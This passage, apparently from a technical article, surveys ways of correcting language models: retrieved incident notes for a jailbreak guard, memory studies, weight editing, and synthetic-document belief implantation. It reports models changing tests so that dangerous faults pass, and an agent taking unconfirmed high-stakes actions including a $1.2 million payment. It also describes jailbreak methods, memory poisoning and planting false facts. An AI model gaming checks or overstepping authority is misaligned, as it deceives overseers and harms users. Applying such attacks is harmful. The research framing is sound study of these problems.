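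Membrane classifies notes by the method of attack, such as persuasion or encoding, instead of by subject, so a request about a new subject can still match an old note. The search collects 15 candidate notes, and another model discards those that don't apply. Removing this filter raised the average attack success rate from 9.1% to 12.7% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, but lowered the false positive rate from 3.5% to 2.6%. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, both rates got worse without the filter.

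The next table gives the attack success rate and then the false positive rate for each attack on HarmBench. GuardReasoner is a guard trained for the purpose, and RAD is an earlier guard that retrieves past attacks. The researchers tested each system on 320 harmful and 320 harmless requests.

| Attack | No guard | GuardReasoner | RAD | Membrane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated refinement) | 91.9% / 1.6% | 21.3% / 6.9% | 36.9% / 3.8% | 16.0% / 4.1% |
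| PAP (persuasion) | 87.2% / 1.6% | 30.9% / 6.9% | 45.9% / 3.4% | 22.3% / 6.1% |
| TAP (branching refinement) | 93.8% / 1.3% | 29.1% / 6.9% | 30.0% / 3.1% | 8.2% / 4.9% |
| ReNeLLM (hidden in a task) | 76.9% / 0.9% | 60.6% / 6.9% | 11.3% / 3.1% | 0.3% / 4.1% |
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 81.3% / 1.3% | 7.8% / 6.9% | 31.3% / 2.8% | 0.0% / 3.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (learned strategies) | 88.4% / 1.3% | 19.1% / 7.2% | 60.6% / 4.4% | 20.5% / 2.9% |

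Agents were harder to protect. On AgentHarm, Membrane let through 53.2% of the persuasion attacks and 44.3% of the PAIR attacks, while refusing 7% to 14% of harmless tasks. Some other guards blocked more of these attacks but refused more than half of the harmless tasks.

The reason for storing both sides becomes clear when the system is built up one part at a time. These averages cover the six attacks and the original requests without any attack:

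| What the guard retrieves | HarmBench: attacks / false positives | AgentHarm: attacks / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.8% / 4.3% | 36.2% / 14.3% |
| Past requests with the guard's verdicts | 42.4% / 1.9% | 30.3% / 12.7% |
| Structured notes about attacks only | 15.5% / 13.7% | 18.7% / 27.3% |
| The same, with criteria for both sides | 13.7% / 12.2% | 20.8% / 29.3% |
| Notes written from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2% / 3.7% | 22.3% / 13.2% |
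| The same, with the relevance filter | 11.2% / 3.9% | 21.7% / 14.0% |

Notes about attacks alone made the guard much better at stopping attacks, but roughly tripled its false positives on HarmBench and doubled them on AgentHarm. Adding a place for exceptions made little difference when the model writing the notes had no harmless case to describe. When it had one, false positives returned to about their original level and most of the protection remained. The good note about the lamp includes the 30-day rule for the same reason.

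Membrane's false positive rates on HarmBench are low partly because the harmless test prompts were easy to recognize as harmless. The researchers had a model write them as counterparts to the harmful prompts. Three of the researchers rated how harmful a sample looked, and the average was 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5. With the notes, the guard still refused 33.5% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that other researchers designed to look dangerous, down from 56.9% without the notes.

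The results also depend heavily on the model. Membrane refused between 35% and 48% of harmless tasks on AgentHarm with the larger Qwen3-32B, and let through 85% of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks on HarmBench with the smaller Qwen3-4B. A developer can copy the notes to another model in minutes, but would have to measure again how many harmless tasks are refused and how many attacks get through before relying on them.

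### Notes compared with retraining on the same incidents

A note takes effect as soon as someone adds it, and anyone can read it to check its wording. Choi and colleagues also tested whether notes do better than training on the same material. They withheld one attack at a time, fine-tuned the Qwen guard on examples of the other five, and tested it on the withheld attack. On average, 0.9% of attacks got past the fine-tuned guard, but it refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless requests. Membrane let through 12.7% of attacks after learning from the new attack as it arrived, and refused 3.6% to 5.4% of harmless requests.

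The comparison favours Membrane in one respect, because only Membrane got to learn from the new attack. Before it did, an average of 23.5% of attacks succeeded against it. For a rare but catastrophic kind of request, a developer might well prefer the fine-tuned guard and accept the extra refusals, though there could be very many of them. On OR-Bench-Hard, the fine-tuned guards refused 94.1% of harmless prompts.

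Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, found an even more extreme case among models that process images and text. They paired harmful requests with harmless rewrites, such as a question about evading taxes and one about reducing them legally. Two versions of the model LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned for safety refused every harmful request but answered at most 4.6% of the harmless ones in any category.

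Membrane's false positive rate also rose in 11 of 12 tests in which it learned from live attacks. In the test where persuasion attacks on agents were the new kind of attack, their success rate fell from 73.9% to 34.5% as notes accumulated, but refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

Notes also add processing to every request, whereas a developer does the training once. Membrane took an average of 12.9 seconds to check a request on the researchers' hardware, or 2.3 seconds without the relevance filter. The shop could probably use a simple search, since it has few notes and its customers aren't trying to disguise their questions about lamps.

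### When a note reaches beyond its incident

The overbroad lamp note was deliberately exaggerated, but models write similar notes from ordinary work. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let models record lessons from harmless interactions, then gave them tasks where those lessons did not apply. The experiments cover six frontier models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

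The experiment that most resembles the use of incident notes was about software repair. In each of ten sessions, a test failed because it was out of date. The code it tested was correct and could not be edited, so the right repair was to update the test. Models often wrote notes such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then gave the models 50 new cases in which the code had a dangerous fault and the test correctly failed. In one case, a permission check gave an unknown user an administrator's rights. The table shows how often each Claude model changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault.

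| Model | No memory | Transcript of the earlier sessions | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.6 went from 36% without memory to 96% with its own notes. Most of the altered tests required the faulty result, so fixing the code later would have made them fail.

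In a second experiment, Sonnet 4.6 started with small chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother. It then wrote notes such as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With its notes, it took unsafe actions in about 80% of high-stakes tasks where it should have checked with the user, compared with less than 1% without them. In one simulated task, it sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account.

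The third experiment is relevant to the flattery incident at OpenAI. Users described a setback caused by uncritical feedback and asked for rigour. The resulting notes led Opus 4.7 to claim flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, so a note that corrects flattery can evidently make a model too quick to find fault. Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect, making all five Claude models more likely to prefer the user's weaker poem.

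A model makes a writing error when its note covers situations to which the original lesson doesn't apply, as in the overbroad lamp note. It makes a reading error when it acts on a carefully worded note in situations the wording doesn't cover. In an audit of 599 permission notes, a judging model rated 93% as broader than what the user had said. But notes in the lower part of the judge's five-level breadth scale still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of episodes, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes still misled it in most settings. It is hard to predict from a note's wording what a model will do with it.

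The experiments were designed to bring out this failure, so the percentages do not show how common it is in ordinary use. The software also loaded the memory into every session, whereas a retrieval system would leave out notes that seem irrelevant. That should keep a note about deleting files out of a payment task. I expect it to help much less with the software tests, because the search measures similarity, and a correct test that fails looks very much like an outdated test that fails.

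Liang and colleagues propose, but did not test, remedies such as recording who gave a permission and for which task, and asking the user before taking an irreversible action based on an old preference. Their results suggest keeping the original transcripts, which usually did less harm than notes. However, transcripts still misled Sonnet 4.6 in the software experiment, and did about as much harm as its notes when it worked through a batch of decisions. The shop should test each note on cases just outside its scope, such as a full-price lamp after 20 days.

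### Old notes and outdated facts

A store of notes can become riskier as it grows, even if each note is harmless on its own. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Remembering More, Risking More* for office assistants with eight memory designs. They replayed part of a long series of ordinary interactions, froze the memory, and gave the assistant a fixed set of 40 requests. They then repeated the test with more of the series in memory. They counted a failure only if the assistant behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content came from something it had retrieved.

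In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university office, failure rates rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that searched widely through old material. The rate for a design that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot. Failure rates for randomly chosen requests were lower but showed the same upward trend. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

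In one of their examples, a model reverts to an outdated value. An email thread asked the assistant to confirm an address and included a corrected postcode, but the assistant used the old postcode, which its memory held from earlier correspondence. The example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it fits the finding from long simulated conversations that models follow a replacement instruction well at first and then often lapse faster than before.

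Summaries can introduce new errors. In another example, two emails listed severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The memory summarised these as a range, and the assistant promised a third employee £20,000.

Keeping only recent notes would avoid some of these problems, but it would also discard notes about mistakes that happen once a year. The shop would do better to overwrite a note when the policy changes, so that the model never receives the old and new return periods together. Each note should also keep its date and the case it came from, and staff should avoid merging notes about different cases.

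Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested a monitor that checks the retrieved material before the assistant replies. It compares the people and details in the request with those in the memory, and uses the age and similarity of each item. It caught 97.0% of the failures in the medical practice and 98.4% in the university office. The reported F1 scores, 0.692 and 0.573, imply that only about half of its warnings were correct in the medical practice and about two in five in the university office. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a warning merely makes the software drop a note or answer without memory, but would be tiresome if every warning went to a member of staff.

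As a model's memory grows, the model can also become less cautious about unsafe notes already stored there. In one experiment, coding agents received a stored workflow that exposed passwords or other credentials, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. In all seven combinations of model and software, credentials were exposed more often as the harmless material grew, and none of the agents flagged the problem.

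### Contaminated notes and attempts to repair them

Some notes are wrong from the start. A customer may wrongly insist that staff approved a refund, a tool may return bad data, or an attacker may plant an instruction through prompt injection. Once the software has stored the error, the model can see it in later conversations and mistake it for real experience.

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixed correct and misleading entries in the memories of several models. The researchers ran three rounds of related tasks and stored each response for the next round. In one version, a simulated user gave biased feedback, praising risky shortcuts and complaining about careful answers. The researchers compared a safety instruction in the prompt with a fuller remedy, which added a tool for correcting the memory and encouraged the model to look up outside information when unsure. The table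 shows how often misleading memories led to unsafe behaviour in the third round with biased feedback.

| Model and task | No remedy | Safety instruction | Instruction and correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, questions | 83.1% | 53.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, workflows | 90.4% | 85.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, questions | 89.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, workflows | 94.0% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
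| Llama-3.3-70B, questions | 90.0% | 65.0% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, workflows | 94.0% | 92.8% | 88.0% |

The workflows are written procedures from earlier tasks, such as how to find a document and send it to a colleague. Repairing them proved much harder than correcting advice in answers to questions, plausibly because a faulty procedure looks like a success. The document arrived, and the record doesn't show that the agent should have checked the recipient first. The agent also has to notice the error before it can use the tool. Membrane avoids this difficulty because each revision starts with a judgement about whether the guard's decision was right. For stored procedures, the shop would similarly need a person or a separate check to identify the step that failed.

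Choi and colleagues also tested deliberate contamination. An attacker who could influence only the feedback Membrane learns from raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 2.5% by planting false notes equal to 20% of the store. A separate attempt to cause refusals raised the false positive rate from 10.8% to 15.4%. An attacker who could write directly to the store raised it to 32.1%. Giving unapproved notes a tenth of the normal weight in the search brought the rate back to 10.8%, because the planted notes no longer ranked high enough to reach the guard. The researchers did not test an attacker who also knows the guard's prompt and writes false exceptions to suit it.

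The shop can use a simpler version of the same idea. The assistant may draft a note after a complaint, but a member of staff should check it against the returns policy before it becomes searchable.

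## Editing a fact or an instruction into the weights

A retrieved note helps only if the search finds it and the model follows it. A knowledge edit skips both steps by changing the model's weights, so the model gives the right answer with nothing added to the context. The shop cannot edit a model it rents, so suppose it has switched to one with downloadable weights. This model learned from an old copy of the shop's website that customers have 30 days to return sale goods, and the shop wants it to answer 14 days instead.

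### A layer as a store of keys and values

The small network in each layer of a model ends by multiplying a vector $k$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Locate-and-edit methods treat this multiplication as a lookup, in which $k$ is a key that represents the subject of the text and the result, $v = Wk$, is a value that holds what the model has learned about that subject.

To find the layers that matter, researchers use causal tracing, which tests which intermediate results a model needs in order to recall a fact. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, explain that this work pointed to a few layers in the middle of the model, and that an early method called ROME edits one of them. The shop's edit would take three steps:

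1. The software runs the model on text about sale goods and records the key $k$ at the last token of the subject.
2. It searches for a value $v$ that makes the model continue with "14 days". The search works like training, except that it adjusts the numbers in $v$ and leaves the weights alone.
3. It computes a change $\Delta$ to the matrix, so that the same key now returns the new value.

Many changes would satisfy the third step, and the best one disturbs other facts least. Let the columns of $K_0$ be keys for a sample of facts that should stay as they are, and let $V_0 = WK_0$ be their values. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, state the problem as

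$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (W+\Delta)k = v$$

The constraint demands the new fact, and the quantity to minimise is the total disturbance to the old ones. For a single edit, the solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{T}S^{-1}}{k^{T}S^{-1}k}, \qquad S = K_0K_0^{T}$$

Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k$ gives $v-Wk$, the missing difference. The matrix $S$ records how heavily the sampled keys use each direction, and its inverse shifts the change towards directions they use little. Without $S$, the formula has the same form as the weight change that Dherin and colleagues showed to be equivalent to adding text to a prompt. But here the software actually adds $\Delta$ to the model, where it stays for every later conversation. MEMIT, ROME's successor, spreads many edits over several layers and replaces the strict constraint with a penalty for missing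 the new values.

### One edit and three questions

The formula also gives the effect on other questions. If a question produces the key $k'$, the edit changes its value by

$$\Delta k' = s\,(v-Wk), \qquad s=\frac{k^{T}S^{-1}k'}{k^{T}S^{-1}k}$$

The number $s$ is 1 for the edited wording and close to 0 for a key that shares nothing with it. The values of $s$ in this table are invented examples of what the shop might see.

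| Question | Right answer | $s$ | Probable answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: "How long do I have to send back something from the sale?" | 14 days | 0.8 | 14 days |
| Consequence: "I bought a lamp in the sale on March 1. What is the last day I can return it?" | March 15 | 0.2 | March 31 |
| Unrelated fact: "How long do I have to return a full-price lamp?" | 30 days | 0.1 | 30 days |

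The consequence is the hardest case. Its key comes from a lamp and a date, so little of the change reaches it. The model also has to use the number in a calculation, and the edit only taught it to say "14 days" after a certain subject. The unrelated fact stays unchanged only while its key is distinct from the edited one. "Full-price goods" and "sale goods" are similar, and if $s$ were 0.6 instead of 0.1, the edit might well shorten the return period for both.

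Ren, Song and colleagues measured all three effects in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026). They let the edited models answer freely and had another model judge whether the answers were right. The next table gives their scores for one edit at a time on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers. SCR is a simple retrieval method that puts the new fact in the context and leaves the weights unchanged, and AlphaEdit is a later method related to ROME.

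| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Consequence | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| ROME | 36.0% | 42.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 24.0% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| SCR (fact in context) | 85.0% | 84.0% | 41.9% | 15.5% |

The unedited model scored only 15.5% on the unrelated questions, which is the baseline for the other scores. Even with the fact in its context, the model got most of the consequences wrong, but it did far better than either edited model.

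The edits did poorly even on the questions they targeted, although papers on editing often report success rates near 100%. The gap is partly because many of those papers only check whether the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Ren and colleagues found that an edited model could produce the correct next word and then reason its way back to the outdated fact, sometimes inventing an explanation to reconcile the two.

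### Protecting stored knowledge with a projection

The objective above trades off preserving the old facts against adding the new one. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove this trade-off by allowing only changes that cannot affect the old facts.

Their software first collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes $S = K_0K_0^T$. It then finds the eigenvectors of $S$, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the sampled keys use it. It keeps the directions with eigenvalues close to zero and puts them in a matrix $\hat U$. The projection

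$$P=\hat U\hat U^{T}$$

removes the part of any change that acts on the other directions. If the kept eigenvalues were exactly zero, then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$ and

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0$$

so every sampled fact would keep its value, however large the edit. The software can now concentrate on the new facts. With $K_1$ and $V_1$ for their keys and values, and $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, it solves

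$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

The first term writes the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits. The software needs to compute $P$ only once for each edited layer.

Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Fang and colleagues keep every direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01, which lets small disturbances through. The projection also protects only knowledge that resembles the Wikipedia sample, which contains nothing about the shop's full-price lamps.

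The method still improves considerably on its predecessors. Fang and colleagues used it to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, taken from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements with test questions about closely related subjects. The edited model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of edited questions and 94.2% of paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. But the score on related facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiment and got nearly the same figures.

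Suresh and Hariharan also tested AlphaEdit on models that Fang and colleagues had not. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B, but the edited Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 preferred the new answer only 45% and 49% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the models' design is the cause. Gemma 2, for instance, rescales the network's output after the multiplication by $W$, which may change the value the edit was calculated to produce.

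### Why repeated edits break a model

An operator who corrects one fact in a model will soon want to correct another. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, were among the first to test repeated editing. They ran small models through a stream of examples and edited them after each mistake. Two existing methods, MEND and KE, used a second network trained to turn a mistake into a weight update. Both worked for the first few edits but soon stopped producing valid ones. In question answering, with about 140 mistakes in each run, MEND's edits succeeded 41% of the time and KE's 9%, and the models' accuracy on other questions fell to zero. The second network had been trained to edit the original weights, and each edit moved the model further from them. Retraining that network would have taken hours per edit.

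Huang and colleagues' own method leaves the original weights alone and adds one neuron to the last layer for each mistake. If $q$ is the vector entering the layer, the new neuron adds $a\,v_p$ to the output, where

$$a=\text{Act}(q\cdot k_p+b_p)$$

Here $\text{Act}$ is a function that is close to zero unless its input is positive. Training sets $k_p$, $b_p$ and $v_p$ so that the neuron switches on for the mistake and stays off for thousands of stored examples. After 2,308 edits, a question-answering model had grown by 4.5%. It still correctly answered 97% of the questions it had been corrected on and kept about 95% of its original test accuracy. Without the stored examples, the model kept only 15% of its test accuracy in the shorter runs. The researchers suggest using such neurons as quick fixes, then fine-tuning the original model on the accumulated mistakes and removing the neurons.

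Locate-and-edit methods kept working through more edits than MEND and KE did, but they also have limits. Suresh and Hariharan extended the AlphaEdit experiment to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
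| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |

A score near 50% is no better than guessing between the two answers. GPT-J's recovery is unexplained, though the researchers say it may be a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B did not recover its general abilities. Its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and after about 5,000 edits it became much worse at judging which requests to refuse.

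Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the size of the weights. If the software makes each edit without accounting for earlier ones, the bound on the size of $W$ after $t$ edits grows in proportion to $t$. If it protects earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the bound grows with $\log t$. If it computes all the edits together from the original weights, the bound doesn't grow. These are worst cases, but in experiments the methods ranked in the same order, and general abilities declined as the weights grew.

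Other researchers look at directions instead of size. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a model's general abilities to the dominant directions of its weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Ren and colleagues argue that the weakest directions in a model's intermediate vectors are the fragile ones, because a small change there is large compared with the usual signal. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different parts of the computation.

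Liu and colleagues also found a way to add edits one at a time and get the result of computing them together. Their software keeps a running summary of earlier keys and uses it to calculate where a joint edit would have put the weights. The equivalence is exact for a single layer and can be approximate when edits in one layer affect the next. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test set and number of edits | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated | MMLU |
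|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |
| ZsRE, 1,000 | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| ZsRE, 10,000 | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% | 70.5% |

An edit succeeds here when the new answer is the most probable of all possible answers, so 49% is far above chance. The method largely prevents collapse, but it does not make the edits generalise. Half of the CounterFact paraphrases still failed, and most of those were already failing after 1,000 edits.

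On harder tests, edits can become less reliable much sooner. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports on a method designed to keep edited facts reliable when a model follows instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

Editing can also make the model worse at using the retrieved documents that the shop relies on for everything else. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits and then tested the model on unedited facts. For each question, a search supplied one correct document, one outdated one and one written to mislead. Qwen2.5-7B answered 59.2% correctly before editing and 45.4% after editing with MEMIT, although its MMLU score dropped by only about two points. Random changes to the weights that cut the MMLU score from 63% to 37% did less damage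 than MEMIT to the model's ability to tell when to trust a document. Cautious fine-tuning on the same facts had a similar effect to MEMIT, so the problem isn't confined to locate-and-edit methods.

AlphaEdit did worst in Anand's tests. The model's MMLU score fell to the level of guessing while the edits still scored 100%, so the edit score did not reveal the damage. Anand used 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to compute the statistics on stored knowledge, which may have weakened the projection.

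### Teaching a fact through synthetic documents

A developer can also teach a model a fact much as it learned its other facts, by training it on many documents that take the fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit. The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested how deeply the model had absorbed each one.

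The facts ranged from believable to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were invented recent events that contradicted the training data, or subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air. The most blatantly false included an inverse cube law of gravity. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences.

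The researchers gave each method a good chance to succeed. For prompting, a model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and edited each one. For synthetic document fine-tuning, a model planned, wrote and revised 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the fact. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

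The researchers tested generality by giving the model tasks in which a false fact mattered but was not mentioned. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. The prompted and fine-tuned models generally used the false facts, except for the most blatant ones. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact but not the whole fact coherently, and it did poorly on all of these tasks.

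The next tests challenged the model on the implanted fact. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, they asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the fact. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact for four turns. The prompted model often gave up the fact, and AlphaEdit's edits also failed when challenged. The fine-tuned model mostly defended the fact and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent.

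Fine-tuning was less successful with blatant falsehoods. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, two of them blatantly false, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. On average, the longer reasoning did almost nothing to help the model recover the truth.

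Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's intermediate vectors, and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or fine-tuning, the probe usually classified the implanted fact as true and the real one as false. Since prompted facts also passed this test, passing it evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will keep asserting a fact when challenged.

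The researchers also trained a stricter probe on both implanted and ordinary facts, testing it each time on a fact left out of training. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The probe identified most of the false facts. It missed only fine-tuned facts of the more plausible kinds, including all those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a fact this way does not show that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

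The experiment is only indirect evidence about corrections, because the implanted facts were false. A false fact conflicts with other information the model has learned, which an opponent can use to argue against it. A true correction should fit in better, so fine-tuning may work at least as well for corrections as it did here. But a correction often has to displace an old answer that appears throughout the training data. The closest comparison is the false events that the training data contradicted, and those mostly persisted. The shop's return period is more like the events dated after the training data, since little in that data would make either 14 or 30 days implausible.

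The study did not test whether teaching a model a correction damages its other knowledge. Resistance to argument can also be a disadvantage. If the shop changes the period to 21 days next spring, a model that sticks to 14 days whatever it is told will be wrong. The poor results for prompting matter less here, because the shop's customers rarely tell the assistant to disregard what it has learned.

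### Turning a prompt into a weight update

When a prompt already corrects the model, the developer may want the same effect without sending the prompt every time. The equivalence worked out by Dherin and colleagues suggests how to do this, but it requires a different weight change for each token. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) look for a single change that fits all tokens as well as possible.

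They run the model on examples with the instruction and again without it. For each token $i$, let $a_i$ be the output of attention without the instruction and $\delta_i$ the difference the instruction makes. The single matrix change that comes closest overall is

$$\Delta=\Big(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

They also add the average of the $\delta_i$ as a constant. The software works through the layers one at a time and repeats the process on further examples, taking small steps. The table compares the original Gemma 3 1B, with the instruction in its prompt, to the updated model without the instruction.

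| Task | Original model, with prompt | Updated model, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |

In another test, the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely. The original comments scored 90.5% for toxicity, the prompted model's rewrites 6.7% and the updated model's 6.2%, but the updated model's rewrites kept less of the meaning. The main results omit scores for the unedited model without the instruction, so it is hard to tell how much the update contributed to a score like 47.6% on capitals. Accuracy dropped considerably when the researchers reworded their questions about the invented facts.

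Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, do include the unedited model. They gave a frontier model access to the weights of the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 16 examples of a task such as giving antonyms or past tenses. The frontier model could run the small one up to 50 times and overwrite any of its weights, but could not use ordinary training. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy was:

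| Version of the small model | Finished runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, no examples | 0.3% | – |
| Unedited, 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | – |
| Updated by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Updated by Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Updated by Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| Updated by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Fine-tuning on the same 16 examples reached 86.5% to 88.2%. The frontier models had an advantage because they recognised the tasks and often wrote more examples. When they could use only the 16 they received, GPT-6 Astra's updates reached 81.0% and Gemini's reached 85.8%.

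Many of the updates resembled Transformer-Patcher's extra neurons, with a key that determined when the update took effect and a value that supplied the task. But the key responded to the layout of the prompt, not the task. When the researchers reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy with Fable 5.1's updates fell to 13%, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%.

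Average accuracy across four wordings rose from 32% to 78% when the frontier model was told in advance that those wordings would count, but the updates scored only 20.9% on five other wordings. A correction needs to do much better than that when customers phrase the same question in hundreds of ways.

The smallest updates are easy to inspect. Fable 5.1 typically changed about 8,500 of the model's 494 million weights. None of the 44 updates that changed fewer than 100,000 weights noticeably harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text, but 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did.

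### When to edit instead of supplying the fact

The shop should put its return periods in the context, because the rule may change, customers ask about it in unpredictable ways, and the answer often depends on date calculations. One sentence in the prompt handles these problems better than the edits tested so far. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, retrieval beat every method that changed the weights, with a large lead on questions about the consequences of a changed fact.

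An edit has the advantage of adding no computation when the model answers. Ren and colleagues found that retrieval made responses slower, while edited models ran at their original speed. This could matter for a model that runs on a small device or answers very many short questions. An edit also makes sense when the developer doesn't control the context. A company that releases a model for others to download cannot add a sentence to every user's prompts, but it can correct the weights before the next release.

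A locate-and-edit method suits only a short, stable fact that people ask for in predictable words. If the model must reason with the fact or defend it, synthetic documents are the better choice, though this requires generating tens of thousands of them and running a training job. A developer with several facts to edit should keep the original weights and compute the edits together. If one edit turns out to be wrong, the developer can then recompute the rest without it.

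## Retraining to remove the cause of a behaviour

A knowledge edit replaces one fact, but many failures are habits. If the shop's assistant gives in whenever a customer sounds hopeful, the 14-day rule may already be in its weights, so writing it in again won't help. To remove a habit, a developer has to find the part of training that produced it, change that part and train again. OpenAI has described doing this to remove its models' harmless habit of repeatedly mentioning goblins.

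### Tracing the goblins to a reward

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. No test score had dropped, and a single mention of a goblin in a reply could be charming.

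GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time the company looked at where the words appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The number of mentions per response was therefore

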